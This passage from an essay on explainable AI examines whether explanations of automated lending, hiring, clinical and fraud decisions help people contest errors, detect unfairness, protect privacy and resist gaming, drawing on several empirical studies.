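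Barocas and colleagues want organisations to at least disclose how they choose their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients, and studying what people do after they receive an explanation.

None of this removes their most serious worry, that a method designed to find the easiest change may hide the fact that a decision depended on something the person cannot change. US credit law has long required lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, meaning the features that counted most against the applicant. An honest list for Ana would start with her postcode. She might not be able to change it, but she could better judge whether the lender had treated her fairly.

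### Evidence that a decision was wrong

Someone who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and tries to qualify next time. Someone who contests it argues that the lender should have approved the application in the first place. Freiesleben and colleagues define what makes a decision wrong, using the decision-maker's own standards. Their definitions involve three decisions, where 1 means approve:

- **The normatively correct decision** is d* = y, where y is 1 if the applicant would in fact repay. A lender that wants to lend to people who repay has made a mistake by this standard if it refuses someone who would have done so.
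- **The epistemically correct decision** is to approve if p(x) > τ. Here x is the applicant's true features, p(x) is the real probability that someone with those features repays, and τ is the lowest probability the lender accepts.
- **The actual decision** is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the features on file.

Suppose the lender requires a repayment probability above 80%, and 85% of people with Ana's true features repay. Refusing Ana is then epistemically wrong, even if she would have defaulted. The mistake must come from the model's estimate, the lender's records, or both.

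Freiesleben and colleagues argue that common explanations can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. In one of their examples, a decision tree trained on German credit records refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382. It seems absurd that borrowing 38 more should make an applicant safer. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about at least one. But the explanation does not show which, and the right correction might be to refuse both.

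A slightly adapted version of their numerical proof shows how this can happen. Suppose a lender wants to approve only people with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model approves everyone whose real chance is between 25% and 75%. It refuses an applicant with a 20% chance and approves a very similar one with a 26% chance. The refused applicant can use a counterfactual to discover an error, but the error is the other applicant's approval, and her own refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for LIME and anchors.

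How much this matters depends on what the evidence is for. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision. Huang and Grote set a lower standard for starting a review, which requires only evidence of a serious enough possibility of error. Evidence that a model prefers a slightly larger loan might well meet it. But almost every model makes errors somewhere, so a low standard could also open many correct refusals to review.

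Freiesleben and colleagues propose three stronger kinds of evidence, starting with disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers a program starts from, and different choices can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 of them approve Ana while 70 refuse her. Only one decision can be epistemically correct, so either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her. The probability that this way of building models gives her a wrong decision is therefore at least 30%. In general,

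P(wrong) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse).

If other models would have approved Ana, her refusal depended on which model the lender used. The refusal could still be correct, but the lender would have to explain why it relied on that model. Agreement among the models would not prove the refusal right either, because a hundred models trained to predict the wrong thing, such as medical costs instead of illness, could all make the same mistake.

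An incorrect record gives an applicant a stronger case. If Ana's payslips prove that she has been in her job for years, and the model gives her 65 points once the lender corrects the entry, the lender must either approve her or admit that it does not trust its own model. To make this argument, she needs to see the data the lender holds about her and find out how the model scores the corrected version.

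The third kind of evidence is important facts that the model never considered. A student whose essay software flags for cheating might produce early drafts. Ana might show that she has paid her rent on time for ten years. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should use all the available evidence, because an ideal predictor does no worse on average when it has more information. In practice, the lender's formula doesn't include rent payments, so Ana would have to persuade an employee, who would judge how much they matter.

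Providing all this would be expensive and could expose business secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if an organisation cannot support people who want to contest its decisions, it is questionable whether it should automate them at all. Their framework deliberately leaves out ethical objections to the lender's standards. If people in the marked postcodes do default more often, Ana's refusal may be epistemically correct and still be discriminatory. They also assume that the lender would like to correct its mistakes, and do not say what should happen if it wouldn't.

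### Letting people run their own tests

Huang and Grote deal with discrimination and with organisations reluctant to find their own errors. They imagine a company that rejects a job applicant called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is another year of experience, but the company would also have hired him if he were white. They argue that he should be able to rely on the statement about race, even though it does not describe the smallest change. There may be no sensible way to say which change is smallest, and an employer free to choose could report only the harmless one. They call this explanation hacking, a term from earlier work by Sullivan and Kasirzadeh.

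The example also casts doubt on whether one explanation could meet all three of Wachter and colleagues' aims. Useful advice about the future has to concern things people can change, but the best evidence of discrimination usually concerns things they cannot, such as race, sex or age.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own what-if questions to the model. The organisation would limit the number, because unlimited questions could reveal the model or private information about others. People would then need to choose their questions well, and they may not know which ones to ask. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on personality tests that employers used to screen candidates. Huang and Grote point out that he may not have realised his illness was relevant to the test. Even after learning that a better result would have got him an interview, he would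 have needed to show that his illness had lowered the result and did not affect his work. They propose case workers who know the law and the model, and accept that this makes counterfactuals much more expensive than supporters had hoped.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) turns a similar idea into a detailed legal proposal. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications and see their scores, but not the model's internals. In Stewart's invented example, an employer rejects Maria, aged 58, because she scored 0.42 and needed 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71.

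Maria's result would give her grounds for appeal, and the employer would have to justify the difference, but she would not automatically get the job. A change that moved her more than 15 percentile points in the ranking would also be enough, even if it did not reverse the decision. People who did not know what to test could ask for a standard set of 10 to 15 tests covering the usual protected characteristics. Combinations of characteristics are harder to cover. A model might favour white men without favouring white women or Black men, and six yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 63 combinations, more than Stewart's limit allows.

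Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among the disputes that had ended, the people challenging the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases when they had some evidence of how it behaved, and in 1 of 11 when they had none. (Another table in the paper counts 13 cases without evidence.) The quality of the organisation's explanation made no visible difference. Four challengers received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four failed.

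These figures do not show that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart says the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down those they cannot prove. One researcher classified every case, and in borderline cases counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Being able to make such claims partly reflects how strong their case already was.

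A company could also cheat by making its system behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run unannounced tests and penalise any difference.

A person also needs more than evidence to challenge a decision. Stewart lists four other ways a challenge can fail: the person may never learn the reason for the decision, have nowhere to appeal, face reviewers with no clear standards, or win and see nothing change.

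## Whether explanations help people find and correct unfairness

In most experiments so far, explanations did not reliably help people correct a biased model, and in some they made decisions less fair. Supporters of explainable AI often say that explanations will help developers, auditors and the staff who use a model find and correct unfairness. Developers, auditors and staff are better placed to see unfairness to a group than an applicant who contests a refusal, because it is a pattern across many cases and she has only her own.

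### Seven claims

Baker and Xiang (2023) make the strongest form of the claim in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, where they call explainability the foundation of fairness, privacy, safety and accountability. Policy documents often pair explainability with fairness. Pi cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that dealt with explainability also dealt with fairness.

Putting two goals in the same document does not show that one produces the other. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, collected 175 articles that connect explanation with fairness and sorted their claims into seven types:

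1. Explanations make AI fair, in some unspecified sense.
2. They let people check a model against a formal standard, such as equal approval rates.
3. They show where unfairness comes from.
4. They help developers reduce it.
5. They help people judge for themselves whether a model is fair.
6. They make people feel that a model is fair.
7. They help people build their own ideas of fairness into decisions.

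Deck and colleagues found many of the claims about explanations and fairness vague about which kind of explanation would help, by what standard of fairness, and for whom. One of their examples is Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' statement that explainability can be considered "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness". A readable model doesn't guarantee fairness, since people may understand it and still think it unfair.

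The sixth claim can also conflict with the others. A good explanation of an unfair model ought to lower people's opinion of it.

### Reading explanations or counting outcomes

An auditor who wants to know whether Ana's lender treats two ethnic groups alike could inspect explanations. Many articles in the survey use LIME or SHAP to measure how much a model relies on a protected characteristic, and some treat a low figure as a sign of fairness. Ana's lender would pass this test because its formula leaves out ethnicity, yet it approves 75% of group A and only 50% of group B.

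Checking whether a model relies on a protected characteristic can also make a fair model look biased. Some students can afford coaching and repeated attempts at an entrance exam, so the same mark may mean different things in different groups. A university might predict more fairly by taking group membership into account, but an auditor who looked only for such reliance would call its model biased. Deck and colleagues conclude that low reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal outcomes.

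The other option is to compare outcomes, which requires no explanation and no access to the model. The simplest method is to divide one group's approval rate by the other's:

Parity = P(approved | group B) / P(approved | group A) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that US anti-discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) define several other comparisons in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. These comparisons need different data, as three examples from lending show.

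| Standard | What the auditor compares between groups | Data needed besides each applicant's group |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The share of applicants the lender approves | Decisions |
| Predictive parity | The share of approved applicants who repay | Decisions and repayments |
| Equal opportunity | The share approved among those who would repay | Decisions, and whether refused applicants would have repaid |

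A lender can check the first two from its own records if it knows which group each applicant belongs to. It cannot check equal opportunity directly, because it has no repayment records for the people it refused.

Lenders often don't have data on which groups applicants belong to. US law bars them from considering gender in loan decisions, and the loan records that Goyal and colleagues used did not include applicants' gender. Privacy rules can also limit what an organisation collects. Without such data, an auditor cannot make any of these comparisons directly.

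Outcome comparisons have a better record of finding bias than explanations do. Amsterdam's developers, the journalists who investigated COMPAS and the researchers who tested face classifiers all found it by comparing error rates. But a comparison does not show what causes a gap. An explanation can suggest a cause, which the auditor can then test. At Ana's lender, removing the postcode deduction closes the gap, which confirms the cause.

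Some causes of unfairness do not appear in a feature attribution. The hospital tool understated Black patients' needs because its makers had trained it to predict costs. The following year's cost was the label, not a feature, so a list of influential features would have left it out.

Explanation software has not always made fairness easy to check. In *Can Explainable AI Explain Unfairness?*, Alikhademi, Drobina and Richardson (2021) used the COMPAS data to compare four ways of explaining models, including LIME. None let users mark a characteristic as sensitive and see how it affected the model's performance, and only one offered any measure of fairness for the model as a whole.

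### Loan decisions with a biased model

If nobody audits the model, a loan officer might still correct its bias one case at a time. Goyal and colleagues tested this with 350 people recruited online, who predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers took the applications from Prosper, a lending site, gave each applicant an invented gender and college, and trained models that were biased against women.

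Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's college instead, and women's colleges acted as a proxy for gender. Everyone saw the model's predictions, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature counted. The model predicted that two out of five women and three out of five men would repay on time, which gives a parity of 0.67, the same as at Ana's lender.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them that the model had failed the 0.8 test. They also told some of the participants who saw colleges which of those colleges had mostly women students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. In the table, "no clear change" means any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

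| What the researchers added | Gender shown: did people see more unfairness? | Gender shown: women's approvals relative to men's | College shown: did people see more unfairness? | College shown: women's approvals relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts only | Yes | Fell | No clear change | Fell |
| Warning, for people without charts | No clear change | No clear change | Only if also told about the colleges | No clear change |
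| Warning, for people with charts | No clear change | No clear change | Yes | Rose |
| Charts and warning, compared with neither | Yes | No clear change | Yes | No clear change |

People noticed the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed a women's college. A loan officer would have the same difficulty with Ana's postcode. The charts also led people to approve fewer women in both versions, even when they could see that the model was unfair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the predictions. Some participants with charts wrote that an applicant from a women's college had not gone to a good college, while those without charts relied on their own ideas of which colleges were prestigious.

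Warning people about the bias made their decisions fairer if they had charts and saw the applicants' colleges. Practice probably does not explain the improvement, because people without charts also judged a second set of applicants and did not become fairer. But the warning only made up for the harm the charts had done, since people with both were no fairer than people with neither. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

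In every version, people's decisions were still fairer than the model's own predictions. Goyal and colleagues recommend charts and warnings to help people notice bias, but not to make decisions fairer. They would prefer organisations to correct the model itself where possible.

### Overruling the model without correcting it

An explanation can also make outcomes more equal without making anyone better at spotting errors. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI system made recommendations, and its mistakes followed gender stereotypes. For example, it tended to mistake women professors for teachers.

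The researchers trained two models that gave identical recommendations but relied on different words. One group of participants saw highlighted words associated with gender, another saw highlighted words relevant to the job, and a third saw no explanation. Accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people who saw gendered words rated the system as less fair than people who saw job-related words did, and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often. They tended to overrule it against the stereotype, whether or not the recommendation was correct.

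Suppose someone overrules ten recommendations that label a woman a teacher, and five of those recommendations were right. Five women professors now get the correct label and five women teachers get the wrong one. The number of mistakes stays the same, but the system's tendency to mislabel women professors as teachers has less effect. In the experiment, the error rates for men and women became more equal in this way.

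When the explanations showed job-related words instead, people accepted more of the stereotyped recommendations, and the gap in error rates grew. Both groups received the same recommendations, so participants were reacting to whether the model appeared to use gender, not to whether it was wrong. An explanation that mentions only income and tenure could reassure a loan officer in the same way.

### Doctors with a biased model

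Clinicians might be expected to do better, since medical knowledge exposed the false rule about asthma and pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in US hospitals. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and about half of them also saw image explanations.

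| Change in accuracy from 73.0% (percentage points) | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians followed bad advice from biased models even when explanations showed that the models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

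Explanations changed the biased model's effect on clinicians' accuracy by an amount small enough to be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

Explanations may add little for specialists even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding maps of the parts of the scan that influenced the predictions brought it to 88.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant.

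### Explanations that reassure

The clinicians' explanations at least contained a clue, whereas Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested the effect of explanations containing accurate information irrelevant to fairness.

One model predicted who would pass the bar exam, which US law graduates take to become lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Its predictions were right 93.7% of the time because most candidates pass, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

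The researchers asked 83 people to judge eight candidates each. One group saw each candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw figures on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this, plus graphs of the candidate's marks and other details, and profiles of three similar candidates. These three profiles showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

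People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They had followed the model in 89% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 75% for the other two groups. They also trusted the model more than the people who saw the least information did. In that least-informed group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, and fewer did in the other two groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

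The experiment shows that irrelevant detail can persuade people, but not that a faithful explanation would have failed. The researchers deliberately left out any measure of how much each feature counted. Such a measure would have shown that the model used only race and gender and ignored everyone's marks.

Explanations can also reassure the people a decision affects. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, describes research at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin in which 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked, some were told how it had reached its recommendation, and some were told neither.

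On a seven-point scale, people's confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 when they learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 when they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Much of the effect on trust came from people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

The press release presents this as good news for courts, and it may be if the ruling is right. If the ruling is wrong, an explanation that discourages an appeal makes the mistake more likely to stand. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons to value people's ability to contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation can make people feel respected without correcting any errors. People were also answering about an imagined case, and someone facing a real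 sentence might be harder to reassure.

### Showing people the bias itself

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) showed people a chart of how biased the AI was against an ethnic group and how much each feature contributed to the bias. The 48 participants, half of them Black and half white, were not experts. They decided whether to grant parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data.

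Each person decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and charts, in varying order. The researchers controlled everything the AI appeared to do, making its recommendations right exactly half the time for every group and using random numbers to set the bias in the charts.

Daish and colleagues measured the gap in each participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates, and between men and women, ignoring which group the gap favoured. The average gaps fell steadily, and the researchers concluded that the charts had made people fairer.

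The number of decisions is another possible explanation. Someone who decides eight cases sees only four candidates from each group. An unbiased person could, by chance, get three right in one group and two in the other, which is a gap of 25 percentage points. Such chance gaps tend to shrink as people make more decisions. The last row of the table gives the average gap to expect from an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, which was roughly participants' accuracy in all three conditions.

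| Average accuracy gap (percentage points) | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and charts (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black and white candidates | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Between men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Expected by chance alone | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort the results. But the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, so the fall could have happened without any change in how people treated the groups. The gap between men and women also shrank by about as much as the gap between Black and white candidates, although the charts contained no information about sex. Repeating the study with the same number of decisions in each condition would show whether people's treatment of the groups changed.

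Even if the effect is real, an experiment with random charts and uninformative recommendations cannot show whether people would correct a working model's bias. Participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time. They also found the system harder to use with the charts.

### Why the results differ

Whether an explanation helps people find unfairness depends largely on whether it includes the relevant fact, such as gender. If a chart lists a college instead, readers also need to know who goes there, and they have to learn that from outside the model.

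Noticing bias is also easier than deciding what to do about it. A loan officer who learns that the model approves too few women does not know which women it has wrongly refused. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged applicants one at a time, which made it hard to pick the strongest candidates for a second look. An auditor or developer with all the cases can see the pattern and change the model or its cut-off. None of these experiments tested people who could make such changes, so they provide little evidence about whether explanations help developers reduce bias.

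Developers often try to correct unfairness by removing a feature that carries information about a protected characteristic. Deck and colleagues warn that this can make matters worse when the same evidence means different things in different groups. The language of hate speech, for example, depends on whom it targets. A detector that ignores the target may learn mainly the patterns common in attacks on the largest groups, and miss attacks on smaller ones.

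The form of an explanation also matters. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared explanations that list important features with explanations that show similar past cases. Lists of features made people rely on the AI more whether it was right or wrong. With similar cases, people relied on it more when it was right and stayed about as accurate as before when it was wrong. But Correll and colleagues also used similar cases, and hid the discrimination by choosing what to show about them.

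### Explanations that serve some groups worse

Explanations can themselves be unfair if they are more faithful for some groups than for others. Suppose a lender explains a black-box model with a simpler model that imitates it. The simpler model matches the black box in 95% of cases for group A, which makes up 90% of applicants, but in only 70% of cases for group B, which makes up the rest. The overall match rate is high, at 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%, but three in ten members of group B receive an explanation of a decision the black box did not make. Popoola and Sheppard cite evidence that explanations are systematically worse for demographic minorities.

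The advice in a faithful explanation may also be harder for one group to follow. At Ana's lender, some refused applicants from the marked postcodes would need to gain both a stable income and a long tenure, while anyone refused elsewhere would need to gain only one. With the same figures as before for where each group lives, 8% of refused applicants in group A would need to gain both, compared with 24% in group B. The approval rates do not show this difference. Deck and colleagues note that researchers have proposed measuring it, but that organisations can manipulate counterfactual explanations to hide it.

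Popoola and Sheppard propose a general standard for fair explanations. In slightly simplified notation, it is

P(E | R = r, A = a) = P(E | R = r, A = b).

The standard requires that people with the same facts relevant to the decision (R) be equally likely to receive any given explanation (E), whichever group (A) they belong to.

Whether Ana's lender passes then depends on which facts count as relevant. If only income and tenure do, the lender fails, because members of group B will more often read that their postcode counted against them. If the postcode does too, the lender passes, because everyone with the same three facts gets the same explanation. The formula does not determine whether the lender should be using postcodes at all.

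People also differ in how well they can understand an explanation and act on it. Popoola and Sheppard use the term "epistemic fairness" for people being equally able to do so, and say no existing measure captures it. To check for it, a lender would have to ask refused applicants from each group what they thought the explanation meant.

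## Who should be told what

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020) and found that most explanations in use served engineers debugging their models, not the people affected by the decisions. Giving everyone the engineers' explanations would not solve this, because an applicant, a loan officer and an auditor need to know different things. Information that helps one of them may also help a thief, a competitor or someone prying into other people's data.

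### What each party needs to know

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, mostly in Europe. One had shown charts of SHAP values to a bank's business team, who could not follow them because they were used to the coefficients of older statistical models. So the interviewee translated the charts by hand, sorting features into those that raised the score, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. Another interviewee said explanations were "for the regulator mostly".

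The right level of detail also depends on how far back someone needs to trace a decision. A consultant who certifies AI systems thought "no, because your balance is too low" might be enough for the customer, while developers and auditors need the earlier steps. Evite and colleagues did not interview customers, so this is a professional's view of what would satisfy them.

Ordinary users are the least satisfied with current transparency practices in generative AI. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 users, 94 people who build such systems and 56 who work on policy. Only 28% of users said current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Just 29% of users had heard of or used system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system and its limitations, compared with 73% of builders.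 Part of the gap may come from features users had not noticed, since the survey recorded what people believed was available.

Someone's role is only a rough guide to what they need to know. The three groups mostly wanted the same things, especially accurate answers and protection for their data, but their priorities changed with the task. When users imagined an everyday query, 12% put information about the system's limits among the three most useful features, compared with 44% when they imagined a health question.

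### What an explanation reveals about other people

Ana's explanation contains information about other applicants. The −17.5 points for her postcode depend on the share of the reference group who live in the marked postcodes, so anyone who knows the postcode's weight can work out that the share is 30%. If the reference group had only 20 people, someone who knew where 19 of them lived could work out whether the twentieth lived in a marked postcode.

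Explanations can also reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. This matters if, for example, all the training records came from an addiction clinic. Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested the risk in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021). Their attacks exploit the fact that models tend to be more certain about cases they were trained on. In a logistic regression, the slope of the output for a feature with weight w is

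w × p × (1 − p),

where p is the predicted probability. At p = 0.99 the slope is 0.0099w, and at p = 0.7 it is 0.21w, about 21 times as large. An explanation based on slopes therefore shows how certain the model is, even if the organisation announces only a yes or no. Someone who already has a person's details can submit them and treat very small slopes as a sign that the person was in the training data.

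The researchers found that slope-based explanations could leak a significant amount about who was in the training data. Methods that test many altered inputs, such as LIME, resisted these attacks better. Explanations that list the most influential training records were riskier still, because the list for a person's result often includes their own record. The researchers could recover large parts of the training data by requesting many of these lists. Minorities and people with unusual records were the most exposed, since few other records resemble theirs.

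The standard defence is differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect what an organisation releases. A procedure M satisfies it if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, one person's record can make no result more than about 11% likelier, since e^0.1 is about 1.11.

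The noise has to be large enough to hide the effect of one record, and one record has more effect in a small group. The table shows the average size of the noise for ε = 0.1, using a common method called the Laplace mechanism.

| Figure released | Group of 2,000 | Group of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode's contribution to Ana's score (−17.5 points) | 0.125 points | 12.5 points |
| A group's approval rate | 0.5 percentage points | 50 percentage points |

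Ana would hardly notice the noise with 2,000 people in the reference group, but with 20, her explanation might put the postcode's effect at −5 or −30. Raising ε to 1 would cut the noise to a tenth, but one record could then make a result 2.7 times as likely. The privacy loss also adds up if the lender generates fresh noise for every explanation, so the lender would do better to add noise to the average once and reuse the result. This noise protects only the reference group. Protecting the people in the training data requires adding noise during training, which usually makes the model less accurate.

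### Checking for bias without exposing people

Protecting privacy can also make it harder to detect discrimination, because an auditor cannot compare approval rates between ethnic groups without data on ethnicity.

An independent body could hold the data on ethnicity, match them with the lender's decisions and publish only totals, so that the lender never sees any individual's ethnicity. But totals can identify people too. If a report says that a bank refused all four applicants from a small community, their neighbours learn that each of them was refused. Adding enough random noise to the totals to prevent this could also hide discrimination against the community, as the second row of the table shows. Letting an auditor see the exact figures in confidence avoids that problem, but the public then has to trust the auditor's conclusion.

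### Copying a model from its explanations

Companies also worry that explanations will help competitors. Milli, Schmidt, Dragan and Hardt showed in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019) that explanations based on slopes carry this risk. Suppose a lender's model is a weighted sum of 1,000 features. A rival who can see only scores needs 1,001 well-chosen queries to work out the weights and the starting value. If each score comes with a slope for every feature, one query is enough, because the slopes are the weights.

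For neural networks with one hidden layer, the researchers proved that the number of queries needed to copy a model from its explanations depends on the size of that layer and not on the number of features. In their experiments, this method took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying a model from its predictions alone.

Without such explanations, secrecy can protect a model for longer than its developer needs. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, point out that trade secret law normally lets rivals take a product apart or invent the same thing independently. An invention that was hard to make usually takes longer to copy, which gives its owner time to recover the investment. But rivals may be unable to copy even a lending model that cost little to develop, because each applicant sees only one decision and only the lender learns who repaid.

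The lender can tell Ana that her postcode counted against her without disclosing how much each feature affects the score. It can also publish its data sources and error rates without revealing much about how the model works. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the case for secrecy is weakest when a government designs or commissions its own model, because the public has already paid for the work.

### Gaming, correction and improvement

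People who know an organisation's criteria may change their behaviour to meet them without having the qualities it wants. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants staff committed to community service. If it accepts anyone who has done ten hours of volunteering, people without that commitment can easily qualify. But it can safely publish a rule requiring ten hours a week over five years, because hardly anyone would do that much just to get the job.

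They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only when four conditions hold:

1. The measured feature is a loose enough proxy to leave room for manipulation.
2. People can change it.
3. The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
4. The change does not make them any more deserving of a good decision.

An applicant cannot change her age or the lender's choice of training data, so disclosing how the model uses them carries little risk. Even when people can change a feature, the result may be good. If Ana's lender published its list of marked postcodes, some applicants might move in with relatives elsewhere.

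| Response to disclosure | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming: someone who would default moves | Rightly refused | Wrongly approved |
| Error correction: someone who would repay moves | Wrongly refused | Rightly approved |
| Improvement: someone becomes able to repay by finding a stable income | Rightly refused | Rightly approved |

Two refused applicants may learn a lender's criteria and respond in the same way. The response is a correction if the refusal was a mistake, and gaming if it was not. A lender that wants to keep its criteria secret should therefore have to show why it expects more gaming than correction.

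### A blocked card payment

Fraud detection is one of the strongest cases for secrecy, because some of the people the system judges are criminals who want to get past it. *Explainability Solution Space* (Mestre, Albert and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative system at a European bank that checks 4.2 million card payments a day, of which about 0.08%, or 3,360, are fraudulent. The system catches 83% of the fraud, and 71% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. It therefore flags about 3,900 payments a day, including roughly 1,100 legitimate ones, and those cardholders may want an explanation.

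Mestre and colleagues recommend three kinds of explanation. The bank would compute SHAP values for every payment and keep them for developers and auditors. It would generate counterfactuals when a customer disputed a blocked payment or an analyst reviewed one. Each week it would build a decision tree that imitates the model, to use in compliance reports.

From their sample counterfactual, the customer learns that the payment would have gone through if it had been under £120 and the merchant's country had matched the customer's registered location. This information would be very useful to a thief with a stolen card. All four conditions for gaming hold, since payment size is a weak sign of fraud, a thief can easily make smaller payments, and those payments would still be theft. The researchers note that fraudsters adapt to detection, but do not consider that fraudsters might learn from the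 explanations.

The customer does not need the £120 figure either. She wants the payment to go through, so advice to spend less would not help her. The bank could confirm her identity, tell her that the amount and location looked unusual, and release the payment. Auditors could still see the exact thresholds.

The recommendation for compliance has a different weakness. Mestre and colleagues rated each method themselves, without testing it on users, and calculated its value for compliance as

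0.6 × auditability + 0.4 × traceability.

This formula leaves out faithfulness, which counts only towards a method's value for developers. The imitation tree gets the highest possible compliance score, even though an auditor who relied on it could miss a fault in the real model.

### When secrecy serves the organisation

A lender that warns that disclosure would let applicants game its model or reveal trade secrets may be right, but it may also be hiding a bad model. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. An agent acts for a principal but has different interests, and the principal cannot easily see what the agent is doing.

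Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal, and the organisations that design and use decision systems as its agents. This is easy to accept for a government department. For private companies, Cofone and Strandburg argue that laws on discrimination and consumer protection create duties to the public. A lender might reply that having to obey the law does not make it the public's agent, and they acknowledge that people disagree about how far such duties go.

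In their analysis, the two sides' interests diverge at two stages. When designing a model, the organisation may save money by skipping improvements that mainly benefit other people, or concentrate on the errors it is likely to be blamed for. A lender, for example, notices defaults more than the good customers it turned away. Later, when someone asks how the model works, an organisation that has cut corners has a reason to keep that secret.

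A lender's objection to disclosure can be honest and still selfish. In this invented example, 100 refused applicants respond to the published postcodes by moving, and the lender now approves them all. Of these, 70 repay, earning the lender £500 each, and 30 default, costing it £5,000 each. The lender loses £150,000 − £35,000 = £115,000. If each of the 70 gains £2,000 from having the loan, they gain £140,000. Leaving aside the effects on the defaulters and the cost of moving, disclosure produces a net benefit of £25,000, but the lender would still oppose it.

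Outsiders rarely have such figures, so Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with information that is of little use to cheats or competitors: how decisions differ between groups, and how often the system wrongly approves and wrongly refuses people in each. They call the pattern of errors an error profile. Their reasoning depends on how good the system is:

- **Few errors in any group.** The system is usually hard to game, because it measures something close to what matters. A commercial developer has its best case for trade secrecy here, since the system probably took real investment.
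- **Many errors of both kinds.** There is little worth copying and little accuracy for gaming to damage, so the organisation should normally disclose the details.
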